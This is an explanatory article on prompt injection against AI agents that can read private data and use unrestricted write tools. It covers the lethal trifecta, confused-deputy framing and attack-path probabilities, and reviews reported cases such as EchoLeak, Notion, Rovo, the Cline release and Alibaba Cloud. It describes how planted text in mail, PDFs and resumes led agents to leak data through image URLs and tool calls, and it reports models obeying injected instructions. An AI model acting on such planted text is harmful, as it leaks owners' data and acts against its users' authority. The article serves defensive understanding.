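# Prompt injection in AI agents with access to sensitive data and unrestricted write tools

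## Agents, tools and instructions planted in data

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on large language models. An attacker plants instructions in material the software will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. In a chatbot that only answers questions, the usual result is a wrong or silly answer. An AI agent can also search a mailbox, edit files and send messages, so planted instructions can lead it to do something its owner forbids and cannot undo. The damage depends less on the wording of the attack than on what the agent can access and whether ordinary software limits its actions there.

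### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. To act on anything else it needs tools, which are functions that a surrounding program offers to it: search the mail, fetch a page, write a file. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a short definition after crowdsourcing 211 competing ones: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.) Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, the developer guides of two leading AI companies, describe essentially the same loop:

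1. The program sends the model the user's request, together with a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a structured request: the name of a tool and a value for each of its arguments.
3. The program reads those values and runs the tool.
4. The program sends the conversation back to the model with the tool's output added to it.
5. The model either asks for another tool, which returns the loop to step 3, or writes a final answer.

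A developer can place a check between steps 2 and 3, because a tool call has no consequences until other software carries it out. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." Most tools run in the developer's own program, where the developer controls that point. For a few, including web search and web fetch, Anthropic's servers normally run the tool and return the output to the model before the developer's program receives any response, so a check in that program would come too late.

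Step 4 matters just as much. Whatever the tool returned, including an email from a stranger, is now in the same running text as the user's request, and every later tool call depends on all of that text. The agent needs this text as short-term memory to carry out a task of several steps.

### Planners, reads and writes

An agent's planner, normally the model itself, picks the next tool and fills in its arguments. If a user asks for the flight number in the latest itinerary, the planner chooses the mail search and the words to search for. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review how such systems grant permission in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They treat the planner's output as a proposal, which the surrounding system must still allow or refuse.

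A sensitive read is a tool call that brings private or restricted data into the agent's context (the text the model works from). Searching a mailbox for a payslip is an example. The read itself does not disclose the data to outsiders, but it lets the planner copy the data into the arguments of any later call.

A write tool changes something outside the agent or sends data out. Obvious examples are tools that send mail, edit a shared calendar or delete a file. A less obvious one is a tool that fetches web pages, because the request sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and an address can contain data.

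A write tool is unrestricted when the planner can choose any recipient, destination and content. OpenAI's guide includes a sample function that takes the recipient and body of an email from the model's call. The sample only prints them, but if it were connected to a real mail service, it would send the message to whatever address the planner wrote. The guide also recommends, as general engineering advice, that the model should not fill in values the program already knows. For instance, a refund function can take its order number from the program. A planner that goes wrong could still trigger that refund at a bad moment, but it could not pick a different order.

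Account permissions do not usually supply the missing limit. Many services grant access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize an application to act on an account. Surapani and colleagues note that an OAuth permission such as "email.send" does not restrict who receives the mail or what it contains, so an agent with that permission can send mail to anyone.

### Where the term came from

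In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was told to translate a passage but followed an instruction inside the passage instead. A day later Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. If a program builds its query by inserting whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type something that the database runs as a command. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

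In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. A database handles commands and data separately, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the tokens so far. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to give priority to its instructions or by marking certain passages as data, but neither method guarantees that the model will keep instructions and data separate.

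That claim is about guarantees, so it can hold even if far fewer attacks succeed. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and about 6,000 attempts failed. In *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison accepted in June 2026 that the laboratories' training appears to have made these attacks much harder, but he still advised against deploying a system in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

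In Goodside's examples, the attack was in the text submitted for translation. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, noticed that the attack need not come from the user. If an application retrieves web pages or documents while it works, an outsider can plant instructions in whatever it is likely to retrieve. The researchers called this indirect prompt injection. The outsider can put the text on a public page or send it by email. The researchers' demonstrations worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat and test applications built on GPT-4, and their list of possible future attacks included one on assistants that read mail, access personal data and send mail.

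The same mechanism can work without an attacker. In 2024 someone built a question-answering demo on the documentation of one of Willison's software projects. The release notes contained a sample command telling a model to play a witty gerbil. When asked about the meaning of life, the demo retrieved that passage and answered as a gerbil.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, a different attack in which a user tries to get past the model's safety training, for example to obtain instructions for making a weapon. A successful jailbreak produces text. In March 2024, Willison argued in the series *Prompt injection* for keeping the terms separate, because prompt injection targets the application built around the model, and the harm it can do grows with what the application can do.

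Definitions of prompt injection differ on whether the user can be the attacker. Willison applies the term when a program has joined trusted and untrusted text into one prompt, so a user who tricks a translation app counts as an injector. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* requires a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who misleads the model. The third-party definition is more useful for an agent working in its user's own mailbox, because a user who wants private mail sent to a stranger can ask the agent to send it. Below, "prompt injection" has that meaning unless qualified.

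A filter trained on jailbreaks can miss prompt injections because it is trained to detect requests that are dangerous in themselves. A request to forward last month's sales figures is ordinary when it comes from a mail assistant's user, but it is an attack if it comes from planted text. The planted text doesn't have to look like a command, either. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. To stop such attacks, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context needed to do so.

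Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap, because attackers can use jailbreaking techniques to break defences against injection, especially when the defence is another model acting as a detector.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker uses the untrusted content to influence the planner, which can then read the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft.

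The third capability is easy to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image, as well as any link the user might click. People can accidentally combine all three capabilities, because the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, encourages users to mix tools from different suppliers. Each supplier can secure its own product but can't control which other tools people use with it. Researchers have also found all three capabilities together in single products, including some from Microsoft and GitHub.

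OpenAI uses two terms from older security practice. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. This framing is broader than the trifecta, which covers only data theft, because a sink may be any harmful action. Willison acknowledged this gap in the trifecta in November 2025 when he welcomed Meta's "Rule of Two", which adds changing outside systems to the list of dangerous capabilities.

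*Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, course slides from the University of Texas, illustrates the gap with an agent that can use a command shell. The user asks for a summary of new mail, and hidden text in one message directs the agent to delete files. Deletion and disclosure are both serious, but the slides stress that only deletion can be undone, by restoring the files from a backup.

### The confused deputy

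The underlying fault is older than language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write to that directory.

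The compiler had authority over that file, but the user did not. Hardy traced the problem to a program that "serves two masters" and could not state whose authority it was using for each task. The output routine was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the compiler gained its extra permission. Much the same happens when a developer adds a send function to a program that previously only summarised mail. The summarising code is unchanged, but text from strangers can now steer a tool that acts with the owner's authority.

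Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and could give it only capabilities they already held.

David C recommends treating prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem, but warns that programmers can repair a classical deputy, while a language model is "inherently confusable". Surapani and colleagues also class it as a variant of that problem, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. The comparison is imperfect, because Hardy's compiler did exactly what its code prescribed, while no fixed rule determines a planner's choice. The person running the compiler was also entitled to do so, whereas an attacker need not be a user of the agent at all. Hardy's remedy still applies, at least in part, because it limits what the program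 may do and does not rely on the program's judgement.

### The mail assistant

Willison's favourite hypothetical target is a personal assistant that reads, searches and sends mail for its owner. The running example here is a simplified version, called the mail assistant, which has three tools.

| Tool | What the planner chooses | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Read new mail | Which messages to open | Brings in text that anyone can send, along with private messages |
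| Search the mailbox | The search terms | A sensitive read, covering everything the owner has kept |
| Send mail | Recipient, subject and body | An unrestricted write tool |

The assistant has all three parts of the trifecta, and the inbox alone supplies two of them. The owner usually asks only for a summary of new mail. OpenAI advises users to prefer specific requests, because hidden text can more easily mislead the model when it is asked to review the mail and take any necessary action. But even to summarise the mail, the assistant must read messages from strangers while it has access to the search and send tools.

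The prohibited effect is mailbox content, whether copied or summarized, reaching an address that the user did not name. If the user asks the assistant to send a flight number to a partner and gives the partner's address, no rule is broken. Sending the same flight number to any other address is a violation, even if the message looks harmless and the user never notices. A misleading summary shown only to the user is a different kind of fault. If a planner outputs a request to send private mail to a stranger, the prohibited effect occurs only when the software that runs the send tool acts on that request.

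## How a planted instruction ends in a prohibited effect

Suppose the mail assistant's owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and one of the new messages comes from an attacker who wants the owner's payslips. The attacker gets them only if six things happen in order:

1. The planted text enters the context. The assistant calls its read tool, and the program adds the attacker's message to the text that already holds the owner's request.
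2. The planner adopts the instruction and begins to treat finding the payslips as part of its task.
3. A sensitive read runs. The planner calls the mailbox search with terms that match the payslips, and the program adds the results to the context.
4. The planner copies the private data into a write call. It requests the send tool, with the attacker's address as the recipient and the payslip figures in the body.
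5. The program admits the call. Nothing outside the planner limits the send tool, so the program checks at most that the request has the right format.
6. The mail service delivers the message.

The attacker does not need to log in to anything. Surapani and colleagues ask two separate questions about a tool call: who passed authority to whom, and where the content behind the call came from. The payslip message looks legitimate on the first question, because the owner authorized the assistant and the assistant called its own tools. The problem appears only when someone traces the send call back to a stranger's email.

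Step 2 is the hardest to observe. A program can log every tool call, but the log does not show when the planner began to treat the stranger's text as part of its task. People infer this from the search and send calls that follow.

Step 3 is sometimes unnecessary, because the private data is already in the context. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this shorter path in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, arguing that permission to read data does not include permission to pass it on. They gave models an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked for a tool call that would prepare a product offer. A memo from an untrusted source presented those details as required by the procedure. An explicit policy restricted the use of the details in 90 of the 120 sessions, and in 40 of those 90 the model still put protected values into the call. The researchers captured the calls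 locally, so no data went anywhere.

The owner may not notice, because a model can make such a call without mentioning it in its final answer, as Dong and colleagues observe, and the summary of the morning's mail may still be accurate. In *The Devil is in the Context*, a classification of injection attacks written with Microsoft's security team, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) call attacks "task preserving" if they are meant to leave the user's task intact while causing something else.

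A planted instruction can also take effect days after the agent reads it. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that stores the details of an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. Whatever the attacker put into the invoice is stored on Monday and takes effect on Tuesday, in response to a new request that contains nothing suspicious.

### Permitted calls in a forbidden sequence

Someone who checked the assistant's three calls one at a time could approve them all. Reading new mail is the task, searching the mailbox is routine, and the owner installed the send tool on purpose. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, call this kind of failure "permission laundering". In their example, an agent preparing an executive summary reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarizes both and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has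 permission for every call, but together the calls send out salary data meant for internal use.

When an agent summarizes a restricted file, the rule about who may open the file does not automatically apply to the summary. Unless software records where the summary came from, the send tool will handle it like any other text.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, distinguish local violations from cumulative ones. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is evident from the proposed call and its arguments, while a cumulative violation is visible only when the call is considered together with earlier events. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows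 into a report file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but sending the file would break the user's original restriction because it contains the raw rows.

Whether every call the mail assistant made was permitted therefore depends on what the permission covers. If it covers tools, all three calls pass. If it covers only recipients the user named, the send call fails, because a request for a summary names no recipient. That violation is visible in that one call, and simply comparing its recipient with those the user named would catch it. The invoice case is harder because the auditor is an approved recipient. To catch it, the owner needs a rule about content as well as addresses, and some way to tell what the attachment was made from.

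Such sequences can arise without any attacker. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to read a document meant for partners, then a confidential quarterly report, and then to send a combined summary to an external partner. Each read looks safe, and neither document carries a warning that the model can read. Wu and Gong built 60 cases in which similar hidden facts made an action forbidden, and each of the five models they tested took the action in at least 54. Prompt injection exploits the same general weakness, which is that a workflow can be forbidden even when each call in it is permitted.

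### Proposal, admission and effect

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, September 2026) studies what goes wrong when several security controls handle the same request in turn. It separates three events. A proposal occurs when the planner emits a candidate action, admission when a security control authorizes that action in a standardized form, and an effect when the software at the end of the chain commits a change in the outside world. In the payslip attack, the planner makes the forbidden proposal in step 4, a control admits it in step 5, and the effect occurs in step 6.

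A planner can propose a forbidden action without causing a harmful effect, and a harmful effect can occur without a forbidden proposal. In the first case, a control may reject the proposal. In the second, the planner may propose something harmless, but other software may then change or misinterpret the parameters in a way that causes harm. A count of forbidden proposals can therefore be higher or lower than the number of harmful effects. Zheng and Yang count effects, and Hossain and colleagues likewise say that an attacker has succeeded only if the violating effect executes.

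Other researchers make much the same distinction in different terms. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, writes C for a model's selection of a request outside the task's authority and H for the case in which that request also executes. Changing permissions can alter H without altering C. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, separates what induced an action from what authorizes it. The paper adds that an action does not gain authority by recurring in the agent's history. An outsider's instruction is therefore still unauthorized after the planner has copied it into its notes and repeated it several times.

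Approval of a tool call protects the user only if it applies to the exact call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares two ways for a user, Alice, to approve a reply that her agent is about to send. In the looser version, her approval permits the next use of the send tool, whatever the recipient or text. If an injected call comes first, it uses up her approval and sends out the private data, even though her decision to approve the reply was sensible. The control then blocks her own reply. In the stricter version, she approves the exact recipient and text, so an injected call can pass only if it is identical to the reply she wanted to send.

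The mail assistant has neither kind of approval. Its program parses the planner's request and runs it without a separate check on whether to admit it.

### The probability of the effect

Because each event on the path requires the one before it, the chance of the effect is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(effect) = P(text enters) × P(call proposed | text enters) × P(call admitted | call proposed) × P(effect carried out | call admitted)

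The vertical bar means "given that", and "call" means a call that would cause the prohibited effect. The probability that the planner proposes such a call is the planner's failure rate, which covers steps 2 to 4 of the path.

The figures in the following table are invented. In this example, the planted text always enters the context and the mail service always delivers what it receives, so both probabilities are 1.

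| How often the planner proposes the forbidden call | Effect with no gate | Effect with a gate that admits 2% of such calls |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 5% | 0.1% |
| Always | 100% | 2% |

The 0.1% is 0.05 × 0.02. Without a gate, the probability of admission is 1, so the chance of the prohibited effect equals the planner's failure rate.

Hagverdiyev measured these stages separately by testing five small open models, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. After each model read the planted text, Hagverdiyev recorded its next request and submitted it under several sets of permissions. The planted text reached the model in 6,393 of 6,400 runs. Of the 6,374 valid decisions that followed, 2,054 (32%) were requests outside the task. Under a broad credential, which put no limit on actions or resources, 1,649 of these (80%) executed,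 so about 26% of valid decisions ended in a harmful execution. Under credentials limited to the actions and resources each task needed, none of the 2,054 requests executed.

The models' requests were the same in every condition, so only the permissions can explain that difference. No limit on scope blocked the 405 requests that failed under the broad credential, and Hagverdiyev warns against crediting such failures to the defence. They can also distort comparisons between models. Gemma 3 4B made 5.6 times as many out-of-scope requests as Qwen3 4B (636 against 113), but only 4 times as many of its requests executed (454 against 113), so counting only executions would have understated the gap between the two planners.

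The formula needs care when an attacker can adapt. A gate's 2% error rate is an average over some collection of forbidden calls. If an attacker works out which calls the gate wrongly admits and steers the planner towards them, the chance of admission approaches 100%. The probabilities are conditional because the gate's error rate has to refer to the calls a manipulated planner would propose, which may differ from the calls in the gate's test set.

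It also describes a single attempt, but an agent can try something else after a refusal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a planner proposes 50 different forbidden calls and that each has an independent 2% chance of being admitted. The chance that at least one is admitted is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Repeating an identical call gains nothing against a fixed rule, but it may wear down a human approver. The strongest attacker considered in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tries every variant of every attack in a library and floods the user with approval requests.

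### Planner failure when nothing limits the write

An unrestricted write tool admits every call by definition, and a working mail service delivers almost everything it accepts. Once the planted text is in the context, the chance of the prohibited effect is therefore roughly the planner's failure rate. An owner who keeps such a tool can lower the risk only by keeping hostile text or private data away from the planner, or by finding a planner that fails less often.

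The missing gate is arguably just as much a cause as planner failure, since the effect needs both a planner that proposes the call and a program that runs it, and the formula gives neither priority. But the developer decides whether to restrict the tool before any attack. If the tool is unrestricted, the planner's response to the hostile text is the last step whose outcome is still open, and the attacker wrote that text to influence the response. Planner failure is decisive in this sense, but the planner is not necessarily the best thing to repair. In the invented example, halving the planner's failure rate halves the risk, while adding the gate divides it by 50.

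Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue informally in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that no fixed policy can reduce the failure rate to zero without blocking some legitimate work. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy which holds that the same flow of information can be proper or improper depending on the parties, the type of information and the conditions under which it moves. One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on that statement if it is true, but an attacker may send an identical email in which it is false. An agent that ignores all such statements to prevent the attack will also refuse genuine requests.

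This argument is strongest for agents that must act on other people's claims and cannot check them. It is weaker for an agent that can ask the head of department, and much weaker for the mail assistant's usual task. When the owner has asked only for a summary, nothing a stranger writes can authorize a message to that stranger, so a rule against sending messages during summary requests would block no work the owner requested. Even for open-ended tasks, the argument does not establish how often a planner would fail.

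Some security researchers assume the worst instead of estimating the rate. Zheng and Yang treat the planner as compromised in every attack and start their tests with the attacker's preferred action already in place. The strongest attacker in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* controls a model that obeys with probability 1. These assumptions correspond to the bottom row of the table. The result then depends entirely on the controls outside the planner. The mail assistant has no such controls, so it loses the payslips every time.

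### What counts as a planner failure

Even when a planted instruction misleads the planner, a gate can prevent the prohibited effect by denying the call. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives an example from software development in which one agent runs a project's tests and another edits the source code. The test output contains a planted instruction for the testing agent to replace a security key in the source. The testing agent may well attempt the change, but the surrounding program refuses because that agent has permission only to run tests.

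It is harder to say whether planner failure is necessary, because the answer depends on what counts as failure. A reasonable test is whether the planner proposed a call, including its arguments, that the user's request and the owner's rules did not authorize. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* applies nearly the same test to executed calls, requiring any call that changes something to match what the user's request authorizes. Hagverdiyev uses a narrower test based on permitted pairs of action and resource, so a planner that made a permitted call with an altered message body would not count as compromised.

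In some attacks, planted text changes only the content of a call that the user requested. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. An instruction hidden in a log file causes the agent to add environment variables, which are program settings that often include passwords, to the report. The tool and the recipient are both correct, but this is still a planner failure because the planner let the planted text determine what went into the report.

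A false value is harder to classify. Girrens and Wang point out that an attacker can misdirect a payment without planting an instruction. The user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the agent takes exactly the steps the user intended, and the money goes to an account number that the attacker put on the invoice. The user did not mean to authorize that payment, so by the test above the planner has failed. But a careful clerk with only that invoice would have made the same payment. It makes sense to blame the planner if it also had the supplier's usual account number and ignored the mismatch. If it had nothing to compare the number with, the fault lies with a process that takes the account number from an unverified document. The attack is also not strictly prompt injection, since the invoice contains false data and no instruction. But the loss is the same, and a better planner would not reliably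 prevent it.

Users also sometimes tell an agent to act on a document. Chang and colleagues imagine a document that includes an instruction to send the completed report to a particular address. That instruction is part of the text to summarize if the user wants a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Qu and colleagues propose that when a user explicitly delegates trust to outside content, actions drawn from that content are authorized within the delegated scope. For example, a user might tell the agent to follow a recipe. On that view, the planner fails if it obeys an instruction the recipe's author has added to email the user's contacts, but not if it follows the recipe itself and the result is bad. This proposal is difficult to apply because people seldom state the scope precisely.

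Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how far a model respects such differences in delegation. They gave an email assistant the same messages under two kinds of request. One asked only for a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing, while the other asked it to reply and confirm receipt. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, replied more than 97% of the time when the user had asked it to. When the user had asked only for a summary, it still replied 54% of the time if the email falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to reply, and 50% of the time if a neutral sentence replaced that claim. Most of these failures therefore did not depend on the false claim. A grader who did not know what the user had asked for could not have identified them from the replies.

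The planner may also lack the facts it needs. Wu and Gong describe a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The human resources department has temporarily placed a restricted planning document in the folder under a harmless name, and the agent shares it with everything else. The call breaks the owner's rules, so the simple test would again count it as a failure, even though the planner did what its user asked and had nothing in its context that revealed the restriction. Such cases are better counted separately because more resistance to planted instructions would not prevent them, but a gate that could check the organization's records might.

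In other cases, the effect does not go through the agent's tools. Chang and colleagues discuss a demonstration in which a user asked a command-line assistant about one customer in a spreadsheet. A planted instruction in one cell caused the model to include data from other rows in its answer, encoded as a control sequence for the terminal, the program that displays the text. When the macOS Terminal displayed the answer, it interpreted the sequence and made a network request containing the data. Because the planner had not selected a tool to send data, a gate on tool calls would not have stopped the request.

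Chang and colleagues treat a final answer as an action, and by that standard the planner did fail, because it followed instructions in a stranger's text and put data into the answer that the user had not requested. The terminal then acted as a write tool, although nobody had listed it as one. Zheng and Yang make the general point that email, web requests, browsers, command shells and remote agents may all be able to send out the same data. A gate on the mail assistant's send tool would reduce the risk from that tool, but the assistant could still leak the payslips if the program that displays its summaries automatically loaded images from addresses in the text. The formula has to include every such route, with a probability of admission of 1 for any that is unguarded.

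Finally, a prohibited effect can arise after the planner has finished. An approved call may start other software that contains hostile code. Bouras and colleagues note that permission to run a project's tests is in practice permission to run whatever code the tests import. Software may also alter the call itself. In an example from Zheng and Yang, a control approves a payment to a merchant identified by a short name. An adapter, a program that translates the request into the bank's format, has to replace that name with an account number, and a faulty or compromised adapter supplies the attacker's account number. A check on the tool's name passes because the operation is still a payment. The adapter can even attach a valid digital signature, which proves only that the adapter produced the request.

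The planner proposed the right payment and the control allowed it, but the bank carried out a different one. Even a planner that never failed would not have prevented this. The product formula leaves this case out because it applies only when the call that runs is the one the control allowed.

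## Publicly reported cases

The mail assistant is hypothetical, but researchers have reproduced the same sequence of actions in products that companies use every day. Most of the cases below are demonstrations that the researchers reported to the vendor. The exceptions are a software release that an intruder published and a cloud provider that put instructions for AI agents in its own error messages.

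### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by retrieving material from a worker's Microsoft services. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed an attack, which it named EchoLeak, in which an outsider could steal some of that material by sending the worker an email. Instructions planted in the email took effect when Copilot retrieved it while answering a question, so the victim did not have to click anything.

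The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes several safeguards that failed in turn. Microsoft's classifier screened text for injected instructions, but the attacker's email was worded subtly enough to pass. Another safeguard covered links in Copilot's answers, but only links written in the usual way. The private data left in the address of an image, which the browser loaded automatically, without a click. A browser policy limited which sites images could come from, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams domain that the attack could use.

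Copilot needed no tool for sending data because it only had to write an answer that the browser would display. This fits Microsoft's own classification of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, which the GCVE database lists as a failure to neutralize output that a downstream component then uses.

According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft classified the flaw as critical. Microsoft patched it, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports the company's statement that nobody had exploited it and that customers did not need to take any action. Copilot later had another flaw of the same general type, which Microsoft recorded as CVE-2026-42824. Microsoft said that this flaw could let an outsider obtain information over the network and that the company had fully mitigated it.

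### Two routes out of Notion

Notion is an application for shared documents and databases. Soon after it introduced autonomous agents in September 2025, the security company CodeIntegrity showed that a PDF could make an agent leak client data. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes the test, in which the PDF looked like a customer feedback report and the user asked only for a summary. Hidden text in the file led the agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0, to collect client data and send it to an outside server through the web search tool, a step that ordinary access controls did not cover.

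Notion improved its detection of planted text. It also began asking users to approve any suspicious or model-generated link before an agent opened it, and it let administrators switch off the agents' web access.

PromptArmor's *Notion AI* described a different way to leak data in January 2026. PromptArmor, a security company, uploaded a job applicant's résumé and asked the agent to update a hiring tracker. Hidden text in the résumé led the agent to insert an image whose address contained the tracker's contents, including salary expectations and feedback on candidates. Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside site, but it had already saved the edit and the user's browser had already requested the image, so the data leaked whatever the user answered.

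Notion also used a language model to scan uploaded documents. PromptArmor did not focus on defeating this scanner, because an attacker could plant text in places it did not appear to cover, such as web pages.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on December 24 through HackerOne, a company that handles vulnerability reports for others. HackerOne closed the report as not applicable, apparently before Notion's staff saw it. PromptArmor published on January 7, and Notion fixed the flaw that night. Both Notion cases were demonstrations.

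### Atlassian Rovo

Atlassian makes Jira, which teams use to track work, and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. Its assistant, Rovo, can search both, using the permissions of whoever is signed in. Two security companies independently found ways to make Rovo send out what it had read, and The Hacker News (2026) compared their reports.

In *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, PromptArmor describes an attack that used a prompt injection in an uploaded file. When the user asked Rovo to organize some Jira tickets, it searched Jira and Confluence, added what it found to a URL on the attacker's server and opened that URL. This worked even when an administrator had switched off web search, because the setting did not cover a separate tool for retrieving URLs and nothing checked whether Rovo had composed the URL itself. Anyone who reopened the chat would see the suggested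 ticket changes but no sign of the leak.

PromptArmor calls this a zero-click attack. The Hacker News objects that the user still has to give Rovo the file and make a request, and that only the sending happens without a separate approval.

The other company, Varonis, put the instructions in a link to Rovo's chat. When a signed-in user clicked the link, Rovo ran the attacker's prompt with that user's permissions. In the demonstration, the prompt leaked a private key stored in Confluence through the address of an image. This is a borderline case of prompt injection, because the instructions arrived where the user's own request belongs. A defence that treats files and web pages as untrusted would not cover them.

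Atlassian fixed the link flaw on its own servers on July 8, 2026. PromptArmor had reported the file flaw on May 23 and received a case number, but says it heard nothing more before it published on August 5. As of August 8, The Hacker News could not confirm that the file flaw had been fixed. Neither security company reported an attack on a real organization.

### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. In December 2025, its developers set up an agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports and requests ("issues") filed on the code-hosting site GitHub. Any GitHub user could file an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. Cline acknowledged in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access."

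The agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and edit issues, but not change the code. These limits did not cover a cache (a store of reusable files) that the agent shared with the job that built new releases every night. An attacker who controlled the agent could plant files in the cache, and the release job would then run them with access to Cline's publishing credentials.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan published it on February 9, then removed the agent within 30 minutes. Someone else may have found the flaw by then. According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an account it attributes to the attacker had opened and closed a series of test issues by January 31.

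Cline also began replacing its publishing tokens, the secret keys that authorize a release. It deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry developers use to install the command-line version. A management page showed no active tokens, so Cline believed it had deleted the exposed token.

On February 17 someone used that token to publish an altered version that also installed OpenClaw, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as a popular self-hosted AI agent. The altered version remained the latest version for about eight hours. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) describes OpenClaw as non-malicious and unrelated to Cline, and Cline found no other changes to the package and no theft of user data.

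The harm was small mainly because of what the intruder chose to install. They could have used the same token to release real malware. Cline has since stopped using AI to sort issues, barred any future automation of this kind from having shell access, stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens.

### Instructions from Alibaba Cloud

In December 2026, a developer reported on the Chinese forum V2EX that routine requests to Alibaba Cloud were returning instructions addressed to AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes the messages, which arrived as error responses through the company's official command-line tool. The instructions were to send back the computer's login name, its public network address and the location of the project's code, along with the agent's task, operating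 instructions and list of tools.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the messages and called them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. It said it would stop sending countermeasures in the form of prompts. It also said a high rate of requests had triggered the messages, but the developer received the same message after a single request that carried the tool's identifying string. The developer sent nothing back. There is no evidence that any agent complied, and the company has not said whether it received any data.

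An agent's owner would normally trust a cloud provider's responses. The developer confirmed that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, so a check on the sender's identity would have passed.

### The Promptware Kill Chain survey

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They argue that prompt injection has developed into a way of delivering malware, and they divide an attack into seven possible stages:

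1. The planted text enters the model's context.
2. It overcomes the model's safety training or instructions.
3. It probes the system for data and tools.
4. It persists beyond a single use of the model.
5. The attacker sends it new orders.
6. It spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. It causes the outcome the attacker wants.

An attack can skip stages, and none in the survey had more than five.

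| Period | Cases | Cases with four or more stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 |

The table adds up to 22 cases with four or more stages, while the survey's abstract gives "at least twenty-one". Brodt and colleagues see a steady increase, but the sharpest rise depends on only three cases from 2023. After that, the share rose from 58% to 71%. They also selected prominent cases, so the figures cover what researchers and reporters noticed and may not reflect attacks in general.

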